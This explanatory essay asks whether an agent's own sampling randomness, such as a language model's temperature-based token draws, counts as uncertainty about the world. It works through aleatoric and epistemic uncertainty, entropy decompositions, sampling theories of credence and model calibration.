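# Should an agent count its own sampling randomness as uncertainty about the world?

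## What do "sampling randomness" and "uncertainty about the world" mean?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question. Suppose somebody asks a model for the capital of Scotland several times, in a fresh conversation each time. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses this question as an example, in which the model may reply "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh", or just "Glasgow". The replies differ because the software picks the words partly at random, not because Scotland or the model changed between runs.

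Sampling randomness is the variation in an agent's outputs that comes from drawing them at random, while its knowledge and input stay the same. Uncertainty about the world means that the agent's information leaves more than one possibility open. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from chance in the thing predicted, and they disagree about where an agent's own sampling randomness belongs. "Agent" here covers anything that picks answers or actions, including a person who decides by tossing a coin. Both sampling randomness and uncertainty about the world can make an agent's answers vary, so they are easy to confuse.

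### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Each draw affects the ones after it, so a reply that opens with "Glasgow" will continue differently from one that opens with "Edinburgh".

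The network gives each token a score s, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Before that step, the software divides every score by a number T, called the temperature. Since e^(s/T) equals (e^s)^(1/T), this has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the likeliest tokens even likelier. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which gives less probable tokens more of a chance (Scharringhausen, 2026, *Entropy in Large Language Models*). An older Anthropic reference for developers defines temperature as the "amount of randomness injected into the response".

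The lowest temperature setting is 0. Sampling divides by the temperature, which is impossible at 0, so most software treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

Changing the temperature changes an agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each output the agent may produce in a given situation. It doesn't change the network or anything the network learned in training. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model, which is true of the outputs but could mislead readers about what the model knows.

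Users of the newest models mostly cannot change the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model accepts only a temperature of 1.0. On Claude Opus 4.8, any non-default temperature returns an error, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). So a person who asks one of these models a question gets a single sampled reply and cannot request greedy decoding instead.

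The draw depends on a seed. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from some number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same series. For a single draw, the seed can stand for the random number that determines the result. If the line from 0 to 1 is divided so that each token has a stretch as long as its probability, the model outputs the token whose stretch contains the random number. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) presents a method for faster text generation that accepts or rejects guesses about upcoming tokens. Those decisions did not vary over five runs with one seed, whereas new seeds led to different text.

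### Variation that remains without a draw

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

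The cause is rounding. Computers round at every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, which depends on other users. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can decide which one scores higher. After Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts came out the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how, in models that reason at length before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

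*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports how much outputs varied when identical prompts were repeated on two small, older models. At temperature 0, about 24% of the runs on GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs, and about 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Answers vary less than wording. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), researchers reran four models under greedy decoding on 6,596 phrasings of mathematics problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about evenly in both directions. Software changes can also alter the text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) swapped only the routine that computes attention, one of the network's main operations, and the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts.

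Strictly speaking, this is not sampling randomness, because it involves no random draw. But like a random draw, the load on a server is unrelated to where Feynman was born.

The birthplace example also shows why it matters what counts as a different answer. The two continuations don't disagree, because Queens is part of New York City. An agent's spread is how much its outputs differ when asked the same question many times, and software can measure it directly. *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool that sends a model one prompt between three and twenty times and reports how much the replies overlap. But the number of distinct texts can differ greatly from the number of distinct claims. Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to specify which property of the replies they are comparing, such as exact wording or meaning, and which parts of the process they keep fixed and which they vary. For example,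 fixing the seed and varying the phrasing of the question would measure something quite different from sampling randomness.

### The world, the agent's knowledge, the seed and the output

Four letters help to keep the pieces apart.

- W is the state of the world, or the part of it that the question is about: here, which city is Scotland's capital.
- D is what the agent knows, or more carefully the information it has to go on. For a language model this is whatever training left in the network, together with the prompt and any documents in it.
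- U is the seed.
- Y is the output.

The output is a function of two of these:

Y = f(D, U)

W is not in the formula, so the world can influence the answer only through D, for instance because the training text came from people who knew the capital of Scotland. U is independent of W, so someone who learns that the random number was 0.83 learns nothing about Scotland.

Temperature is part of the function f. If D is fixed and U varies, the resulting probabilities of the possible outputs Y are the agent's policy. Under greedy decoding, f does not depend on U, so the policy puts all its probability on one output. If U is fixed and D changes, for example when someone pastes an encyclopedia entry into the prompt, the answer may also change, but because the agent has new information.

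### Credence and entropy

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bets are one traditional way to make this concrete. An agent with credence 0.7 that it will rain regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Credences depend on D.

Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is, or roughly how hard it is to guess which item will come up. The formula is

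H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over every item on the list and the result is in bits. A certainty has an entropy of 0. A fair coin has 1 bit, the most that two options can have. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.88 bits, so a 70/30 split is nearly as hard to guess as a coin toss.

Entropy is always the entropy of some particular list, and an agent has at least two: its credences about W, and its policy's probabilities for Y. Much confusion comes from measuring one and talking about the other. Even among outputs the choice of list matters. Scharringhausen had 18 models write essays on hundreds of subjects, pooled the texts, and found that temperature hardly affected their entropy per word. For the Mistral family the figure was 0.450 bits at T = 0.3 and 0.475 at T = 1.0. This looks odd next to the finding that almost every reply is new at 0.7, but the two measurements concern different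 things. Pooled essays show how predictable the models' prose is in general, while repeats of one prompt show how much the replies to that prompt differ. (The entropy figures are also rough. At T = 1.5 the estimates came out below zero, which is impossible for a true entropy of this kind.)

### An agent that is 70% sure

Suppose an agent faces a question with two possible answers, A and B, and has credence 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. Each answer is a single token. We assume that the agent's sampling probabilities at temperature 1 equal its credences, though this need not be true of a real language model.

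At T = 0.5, the power 1/T is 2. Squaring 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09, which sum to 0.58, so the probability of output A is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. At T = 2, the power is 1/2. The square roots are about 0.837 and 0.548, which sum to about 1.385, so the probability of A is about 0.60.

| Setting | Probability of output A | Probability of output B | Entropy of the output (bits) | Credence in A |
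|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| T = 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.7 |

Changing the temperature gave the agent no evidence about the question, so its credence has not moved, and 70 cents is still its fair price for a bet on A. Yet the outputs range from identical every time to nearly a coin toss. The temperature can also change a single answer. Suppose the agent outputs A whenever a random number falls below A's probability, and the number is 0.65. The agent answers A at T = 1 but B at T = 2, even though its knowledge and the seed are the same.

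The assumption that each answer is a single token matters here. If A's 0.7 were instead split equally between three possible first tokens, each would have a probability of about 0.23, while B's only first token would have 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so the agent would answer B every time despite being 70% sure of A.

Conversely, an agent can be uncertain and still give the same answer every time. For example, an agent that has not seen a coin under a cup might say "heads" whenever anyone asks which side is up. Its credence in heads is 0.5, so its beliefs about the coin have the full 1 bit of entropy, while its outputs have none. If the coin shows tails, the agent will be wrong every time, though its credence is still sensible. A language model could instead repeat a wrong answer because it firmly believes something false. If its training text kept repeating a false birth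 year for a minor chemist, the model might give that year a probability of 0.999, and its replies would almost never differ, even at temperature 1.

### Four things to be uncertain about

"How uncertain is the agent?" is therefore an incomplete question. It needs an object, and there are four candidates.

The agent may be uncertain whether A or B is true. In the example, its probabilities for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3 at every temperature.

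An agent may be uncertain whether its answer is right. If its credence is 0.7 that A is right and 0.3 that B is, then its credence that its answer is right is 0.7 once it has answered A, or 0.3 once it has answered B. Before it answers, that credence also depends on its sampling policy. At temperature 1, where it answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it should expect to be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

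An agent may be uncertain about what it will say next. The relevant probabilities are then those of its policy, so the chance that it says A is 0.7 at temperature 1, 0.84 at temperature 0.5, and 1 under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, this chance is easy to confuse with the agent's credence in A, because both happen to be 0.7.

Finally, the agent may be uncertain how its plan will turn out, which can depend on the world and on how several future draws combine. Suppose A and B are two pump models, and the agent must order a spare part today and write the fitting instructions tomorrow. If it samples separately each time at temperature 1, without checking what it ordered, there is a 42% chance that the part and the instructions will be for different pumps.

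## Is an agent's own randomness aleatoric, epistemic or neither?

Researchers who study uncertainty in language models mostly classify it as aleatoric or epistemic, and they have put sampling randomness in both categories. Some of the confusion predates language models, because engineers and statisticians never agreed on what the two words mean. The rest arises because a formula for uncertainty about the world means something different when applied to a model's outputs.

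### The origin of the distinction

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*). In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with two questions, whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might be at 50/50 on both. A dictionary would settle the second question (it means head), but no information that anyone could realistically gather would settle the first.

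The difference may not matter if the person has to answer immediately, because they can't reduce the uncertainty before answering. It matters when they can wait or look something up.

Defining aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible" causes trouble because what counts as irreducible can depend on the model. Engineers who estimate earthquake hazards ran into this problem early. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of one method for such estimates, considers a site in the eastern United States. Most of the uncertainty is aleatoric if an analyst treats earthquakes there as random events with a steady average rate, but much of it is epistemic if the analyst models individual faults, whose number, location and stress nobody knows. The total uncertainty is about the same either way. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty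 is ultimately epistemic, as the mathematician Bruno de Finetti held.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define the two kinds of uncertainty relative to the modeler. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' spelling) if the modeler does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that the labels are relative to a setting. Suppose a program has to tell two species of bird apart by weight alone, and the weights overlap. The uncertainty from the overlap is aleatoric in that setting because more weighings can't remove it. If the program also gets the wing length, it may be able to separate the species completely.

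Some engineers, such as Li in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, still hold that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have different sources and fundamentally different meanings, even though they usually occur together. For example, the wind load on a building varies by chance, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, so their model of that variation is also uncertain.

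### Seven schools and a two-model example

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, sorted the recent literature into seven schools of thought. Four of them define epistemic uncertainty:

- by how many models the learner still thinks could fit the data,
- by how much the possible models disagree about the output,
- by how far the input lies from the examples in the training data, or
- as whatever is left of the total after subtracting the aleatoric part.

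Two other schools define aleatoric uncertainty. One counts all the risk of error that the best model of a chosen type would still have after unlimited data. The other counts only the variation in the outcome itself, so the error from fitting a straight line to curved data is not aleatoric. The last school, which Kirchhof and colleagues trace to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen among others, treats "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only as labels that practitioners use to tell each other which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

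Even in a very simple case, these definitions conflict on how much epistemic uncertainty a learner has left after training. Suppose the learner has to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and θ is the probability of "yes". After training, it has ruled out every value of θ except θ = 0, where the outcome is always "no", and θ = 1, where it is always "yes".

Suppose a learner began with a model for every value between 0 and 1 and has only two left, which disagree as much as possible. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree, so it would say the learner's uncertainty is at its maximum. A second school counts the remaining models and would say the learner has almost none. A third looks at distance from the training data, so its answer would depend on how many examples the learner has seen near the current input.

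Both extreme answers are partly right. The learner has nearly finished learning, because one more observation would show it which model is right. But if it considers the two models equally likely, it cannot yet predict the outcome better than chance.

### The entropy decomposition

The disagreement school usually works with a formula that splits the total uncertainty in two:

H(y|x) = E[H(y|x, θ)] + I(y; θ|x)

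Here H is entropy, x is the input, y is the thing predicted, and θ stands for the model's parameters, which the learner may be unsure about. The first term on the right is the entropy y would have if θ were known, averaged over the plausible values of θ. The second term is the mutual information between y and θ, which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about y that learning θ would remove. Researchers commonly call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic.

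Three learners who all put the chance of "yes" at 50% show how the split works. Each has a total of 1 bit.

- The learner in the two-model example, with equal credence in each model, has 0 bits in the first term and 1 bit in the second. Learning θ would settle everything.
- A learner who knows for certain that θ = 0.5, as with a fair coin, has 1 bit in the first term and 0 in the second.
- A learner who considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely has about 0.72 bits in the first term and 0.28 in the second.

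Those who measure epistemic uncertainty by counting models would object to the third result. Under the axioms that Kirchhof and colleagues discuss, this learner has the maximum epistemic uncertainty, but the formula gives it barely a quarter of the two-model learner's.

In these examples y is an event in the world, so the first term measures chance in the world. Researchers who test language models often let y be the model's output instead. The formula still holds, but the first term is then the average entropy of a policy, which depends on the sampling temperature.

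A question has two possible answers, A and B, one of which is true. One of two networks is answering it, and an observer considers each network equally likely to be the one. At temperature 1, the first network outputs A with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.45. The parameter θ is the identity of the network that is answering.

| Setting | Total entropy of the output (bits) | First term, "aleatoric" | Second term, "epistemic" |
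|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| T = 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| T = 2 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

Under greedy decoding, the first network always answers A and the second always answers B, so all of the observer's uncertainty is about which network is running. At temperature 2, uncertainty about which network is running makes up only a tenth of the total. The networks themselves don't change between the rows, and the question has a fixed answer throughout. The "aleatoric" column therefore doesn't measure chance in the world, since changing the temperature is enough to raise it.

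With a single network, θ has only one possible value, so learning it removes no uncertainty. The second term is then zero, and all the variation in the output counts as aleatoric, even variation that exists only because the network did not fully learn the answer in training. When researchers sum entropy over an agent's whole trajectory of actions, they mix the two kinds of uncertainty in the same way at each step.

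Even where y is an outcome in the world, the two terms are hard to estimate separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, including one on a group of image-classification networks, in which inputs that scored high on one estimate tended to score high on the other. The rank correlations were between 0.8 and 0.999.

### How researchers classify sampling randomness

In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) call variation within a decoding strategy "aleatoric" and variation between strategies "epistemic". (A decoding strategy is a rule for picking tokens, such as sampling at temperature 0.7 or sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens.) They had four small open models continue 500 story prompts under five strategies, ten times each with different seeds, which produced 100,000 stories. They scored how much each set of ten stories varied in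 meaning, vocabulary and grammar.

| Model | Type | "Aleatoric" variance | "Epistemic" variance | "Epistemic" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Base | 0.091 | 0.233 | 72.0% |
| GPT2-XL | Base | 0.074 | 0.137 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.224 | 0.229 | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.124 | 0.081 | 39.4% |

An instruction-tuned model is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, that has been trained further to follow requests. In the table, the choice of strategy seems to matter more for base models, though the table covers only two models of each type.

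But Garces Arias and colleagues' "aleatoric" column measures how much each strategy's variety scores differed from prompt to prompt, not sampling randomness. Each score describes how much ten samples differ, so the seeds affect it. But if every prompt produced equally varied stories, the column would show zero, however much the stories varied from seed to seed. The "epistemic" share also depends on which strategies the researchers included. Adding greedy decoding, under which ten stories would be nearly identical, would probably have raised it.

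The study also switches between human variety and model variety. It treats the variety among ten human stories on the same prompt as a direct measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people would write. The variety among a model's stories is a different quantity. On the study's scale of agreement between the two, where 1 is perfect, the best combination of model and strategy reached 0.434.

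Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, also classify the choice of decoding strategy as epistemic uncertainty, together with uncertainty about the model's parameters. They classify variation due to the worked examples in a prompt as aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that these labels are backwards. Ling and colleagues hold the decoding settings fixed, vary the examples, and call the uncertainty that remains "epistemic", although better examples would reduce only the part they call "aleatoric".

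Herbold and Lemmerich first suggest that randomness in decoding could be aleatoric. They then drop the distinction because it is often unclear, makes no difference to many applications, and does not change how one computes the probabilities. They also remark that a new temperature effectively gives a new language model, which suggests another way to classify the randomness. If the decoding settings are part of the model, uncertainty about them is uncertainty about θ and belongs in the second term.

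This works for the setting but not for the draw. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of A, and an observer knows only that its operator chose either greedy decoding or temperature 2, each with probability one half. The output then has about 0.72 bits of entropy. Learning the setting would remove about a third of that on average. The rest comes from the draw at temperature 2 and remains even after the observer has read the whole configuration file. Neither the setting nor the seed would give the observer any evidence about whether A is true.

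Other papers treat sampling as a separate source of uncertainty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish uncertainty in the input, the reasoning, the parameters and the prediction, and allow that each may have aleatoric and epistemic parts. Herbold and Lemmerich describe prediction uncertainty as the uncertainty that stems from different sampling runs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that varying the decoding settings would reveal a separate source of reducible uncertainty, and Taparia and colleagues use a decomposition with three sources. Treating sampling as a separate source avoids having to classify it as either aleatoric or epistemic, but it doesn't settle what the uncertainty is about.

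### Does either label fit?

If "aleatoric" means irreducible, sampling randomness is not aleatoric for any model that allows greedy decoding, because whoever runs the model can remove it by changing one setting, without collecting any data. Rounding differences may still occasionally change the text. Even with sampling on, someone who knows the seed and the token probabilities can predict the output exactly.

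"Epistemic" fits no better if it means missing knowledge of the subject. An observer who is certain that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland and knows the model's policy still cannot tell whether the next draw will produce "Glasgow". More training on Scottish geography might make the model say "Edinburgh" nearly every time, but that would replace the policy without helping anyone predict a draw from the old one.

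The seed is a fact, so people who don't know it are missing knowledge. Their uncertainty about the next reply changes from aleatory to epistemic when the software fixes the seed, but the probability that the reply is "Glasgow" stays the same. The National Academies panel makes the same point about a coin flip. The uncertainty is aleatory before the flip and epistemic once the coin has landed under a hand, but a rational person would accept the same bets at both times.

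Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that nobody needs to find the true category. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots. When a user's question is ambiguous, they treat the chatbot's uncertainty about the answer as epistemic while it is going to ask a follow-up question, and as aleatoric once it stops asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a test that depends less on the particular agent's plans, calling uncertainty epistemic when an available experiment would reduce it. By either test, sampling randomness is epistemic for a developer who can change the temperature and aleatoric for a customer whose model accepts only the default.

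This explains why careful people classify the same randomness differently, and it is probably the best defence of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". But it doesn't specify which uncertainty a practitioner reduces. Suppose a developer switches an agent that is 70% sure of A from temperature 1 to greedy decoding. Uncertainty about the next output falls to zero, and the agent's expected chance of being right rises from 58% to 70%, because it no longer gives the answer it considers less likely. The agent is still only 70% sure of A, so a report that the developer had "reduced epistemic uncertainty" would be correct only if it meant uncertainty about the output.

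The distinction is only partly a matter of intention. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that engineers may overlook this dependence if they model the uncertainty wrongly. For example, ten beams cut from one batch of steel of unknown strength will tend to fail together. Similarly, ten replies from one model have independent seeds but come from the same training, so an error learned in training will probably appear in all ten. A user who attributes the model's errors to random sampling would take the ten matching replies as strong confirmation.

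## When does the spread of an agent's answers express its beliefs?

If an agent is 70% sure of A and answers A 70% of the time, the spread of its answers matches its credence. This match isn't guaranteed, and changing the temperature is enough to break it. But some agents match their answers to their credences because of how they choose, and others because of training. Even then, the random seed contains no information about the world; that information is in the agent's policy, which anyone can estimate by collecting enough answers.

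### Credence as a disposition to sample

Defining credences by bets doesn't explain how a brain could store so many numbers. The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that storing a probability for every combination of facts would lead to a combinatorial explosion. Even if a room can contain only a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, there are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a stove given a sink. With 40 possible items, the number of possible rooms exceeds a trillion.

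Thomas Icard defends a way around this in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (2016). On his view, the mind has a model that can generate imagined rooms, and a person's credence that a room has a chair is the proportion of generated rooms that would have one. He illustrates this with a small neural network that has one on-off unit for each of the five items. Positive links join items that tend to occur together, like stoves and sinks, and negative links join items that don't, like stoves and chairs. The network repeatedly picks a unit and switches it on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of the links from units currently on. After running for a while, it produces each possible room with a fixed frequency.

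To ask about rooms with a window and a lamp, you hold those two units on and let the network run. A chair then turns up 81% of the time, compared with 24% when you hold the stove and sink units on, though the network stores neither percentage.

Icard calls these frequencies credences because a disposition to sample can do what a credence should do: capture how likely things look to the agent, respond to evidence, and guide action together with what the agent wants. It can guide action if the agent imagines a few possible states of the world, adds up how well each action would turn out across them, and takes the action with the highest total.

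Even on this view, the spread of an agent's answers matches its credences only if it draws very few samples per answer. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. It samples from these credences in its head, gives whichever answer came up more often, and breaks ties at random. With one or two samples per answer, it answers A 70% of the time, but with three it answers A about 78% of the time.

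| Mental samples per answer | Probability of answering A | Expected chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.70 |

An observer who hears an agent answer A 92% of the time might conclude that the agent is 92% sure, when it is actually 70% sure and draws several samples before each answer. To recover the agent's credence, the observer would need to know how many samples went into each answer.

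Icard acknowledges cases that don't fit. If a die has five red sides and one green, nearly everyone who has to guess a single roll says red. Someone who answered from one mental sample would say green a sixth of the time, and someone who used three would still say it about 7% of the time. (Icard gives 1 in 54 for three samples, but the rule in the table makes it 2 in 27.) People also believe some things without imagining any cases, as when someone is fairly sure of a mathematical conjecture because the experts are.

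A harder problem is that what comes to mind may depend on the stakes. A hiker who meets a snake tends to think of venom first, even where venomous snakes are rare. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that overweighting extreme events might be a rational use of limited time. Icard cites an estimate that if a driver deciding whether to text imagined crashes only as often as they happen, the driver would need 700 million samples for an even chance of thinking of one.

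But if the mind oversamples disasters, the frequency of imagined snakebites no longer seems to be the hiker's credence. Icard suggests that it may still be, since it guides the hiker's behavior. But the same hiker might refuse an even bet that the snake is venomous, and on this view would then have one credence for flinching and another for betting.

The view also changes what it means to be irrational. Propensities, such as those of a roulette wheel, automatically obey the laws of probability, so a credence of this kind can't be incoherent. Yet people judge that more English words end in "-ing" than have "n" as the second-to-last letter, although every word ending in "-ing" has "n" in that position. Icard thinks the natural explanation is that people use their mental models in the wrong way, perhaps by searching memory for each kind of word separately.

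### Human judgments from a few samples

Suppose A happened on 70% of past trials and B on the other 30%. When people predict the next trial, often about 70% of them say A, although each would be right more often by always saying A. Psychologists call this probability matching, and we would expect it from people who answer with a single mental sample.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, collect evidence that this also happens in more complicated tasks. In one, participants learned to sort objects into two categories from examples and then sorted new ones. On average, their choices agreed almost perfectly with a Bayesian model that weighted every possible sorting rule by its probability given the examples. But in data from more than 100 people, each person's answers to seven test objects looked as if that person had adopted one or a few rules and stuck to them. Correspondingly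 more people seemed to use the more probable rules.

Another study asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best prediction based on real baking times. The guesses also varied between people about as much as expected from the real times.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei object that results like the second are averages over many individuals. They found that about two samples per person were enough to explain the data, and they regard this account as a different kind of theory from Bayesian inference. If each person remembers only a couple of cakes, the spread may also have a less interesting explanation, since people will give different answers even if each is sure of their own.

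Icard describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked each person the same questions twice, such as what percentage of African countries belong to the United Nations. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the individual guesses, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart than when they were on the same day. So at least some of the spread is within individuals. It probably also reflects what they know about the subject, since guesses that were pure noise wouldn't become more accurate when averaged.

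Taking so few samples can make sense because each extra sample takes time. In the table above, going from one sample to eleven raises the chance of being right from 58% to 67%. If each sample takes as long as acting on the answer, an agent that takes one sample can make six decisions in the time an agent that takes eleven needs for one. Vul and colleagues find that, under reasonable assumptions about how long sampling takes, making many quick decisions from very few samples can be the best long-run strategy. Icard notes that people seem to take more samples when the stakes are higher.

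The probability a person states may also differ from the share of their mental samples that support it. In a model called the Bayesian sampler, people estimate a probability by counting their mental samples, then adjust the result toward 50% because small samples are unreliable. In a simple version, someone who imagines rain in k of n samples reports (k + 1)/(n + 2), so five rainy samples out of five give an estimate of 86%, not 100%.

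The model can explain why people sometimes rate "A and B" as likelier than A alone. Suppose A has a true sampling frequency of 10% and "A and B" has one of 5%. With ten samples for A, the average report is about 17%. With only four samples for "A and B", the more complicated event, the average report is 20%. The mental samples are coherent, and the error comes from how the person turns them into a number.

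### Choosing by sampling a hypothesis

The participants who sorted by a rule picked at random, in proportion to its probability, were doing something close to Thompson sampling, a decision method William Thompson proposed in 1933. Its standard setting is a "bandit", a set of slot machines whose payout rates the player doesn't fully know.

Suppose an agent knows that the left machine pays out 45% of the time. The right machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. On each turn, a Thompson sampler

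1. draws one of the two hypotheses at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences,
2. plays the machine that would be better if that hypothesis were true, and
3. updates its credences on the result.

If the agent plays the right machine and wins, Bayes' rule raises its credence in the 80% hypothesis to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. On the next turn, it therefore picks the right machine with probability 0.8.

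Epsilon-greedy exploration is a simpler method. With probability 1 − ε the agent plays the machine with the higher expected payout, and otherwise it picks one of the two at random. If ε is 0.1, it plays the machine with the higher expected payout 95% of the time.

| Results so far on the right machine | Credence that it is the better machine | Thompson sampling: chance of playing it | Epsilon-greedy: chance of playing it |
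|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| One loss | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| One win | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two wins | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Three wins | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The Thompson sampler's choices vary less as it learns. The epsilon-greedy agent picks at random on a tenth of its turns however much it knows, so its choices would vary as much after a thousand plays as at the start. Its behavior shows which machine it expects to pay more, but not how sure it is.

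Even for a Thompson sampler, the spread of its choices measures only its uncertainty about which machine is better. If the left machine paid out 10% of the time, the right one would be better under both hypotheses, so the agent would play it on every turn. Its choices would have no spread, even though the agent would still be 50/50 on whether the right machine pays out 80% or 20% of the time.

### Why a pretrained model's samples can match its uncertainty

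A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. For each token, it receives a penalty, the log loss, equal to −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that 70% of the texts with a certain opening continue with A and 30% with B, and that nothing in the opening helps to tell them apart. If the model gives A a probability q, its average penalty is

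−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

This comes to 1.00 bits at q = 0.5, 0.88 at 0.7, 1.10 at 0.9 and 2.00 at 0.99, with the minimum at 0.7. A model that always bet on the likelier continuation would do far worse, because log loss is very high for confident mistakes. In general, the average penalty equals the entropy of the text plus a term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and that term is zero only when they match. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses this fact to explain why prediction training tends to produce well-calibrated models. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true.

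At temperature 1, such a model therefore resembles a Thompson sampler. Sampling from its predictions is equivalent to drawing a hypothesis about what kind of text this is and continuing the text accordingly. Its answers also vary less when the prompt contains more information. But the model also reproduces chance in the text. After "The coin landed on", it should vary between heads and tails however much it has learned, whereas a Thompson sampler that knew both payout rates would stop varying.

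The argument so far is about tokens, but people who ask a question usually care about what the answer means, however it is worded. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that calibration can extend to meanings. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree on one answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by making every wording of its favorite answer slightly less likely on such questions. If that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have found it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. It is an assumption, though a plausible one, that training finds all the easy adjustments.

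A model can make the adjustment only if it can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. That seems realistic for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation.

Experiments mostly support this. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Small models get more questions wrong, but their answers also vary more on questions they can't answer reliably, which lowers their measured confidence.

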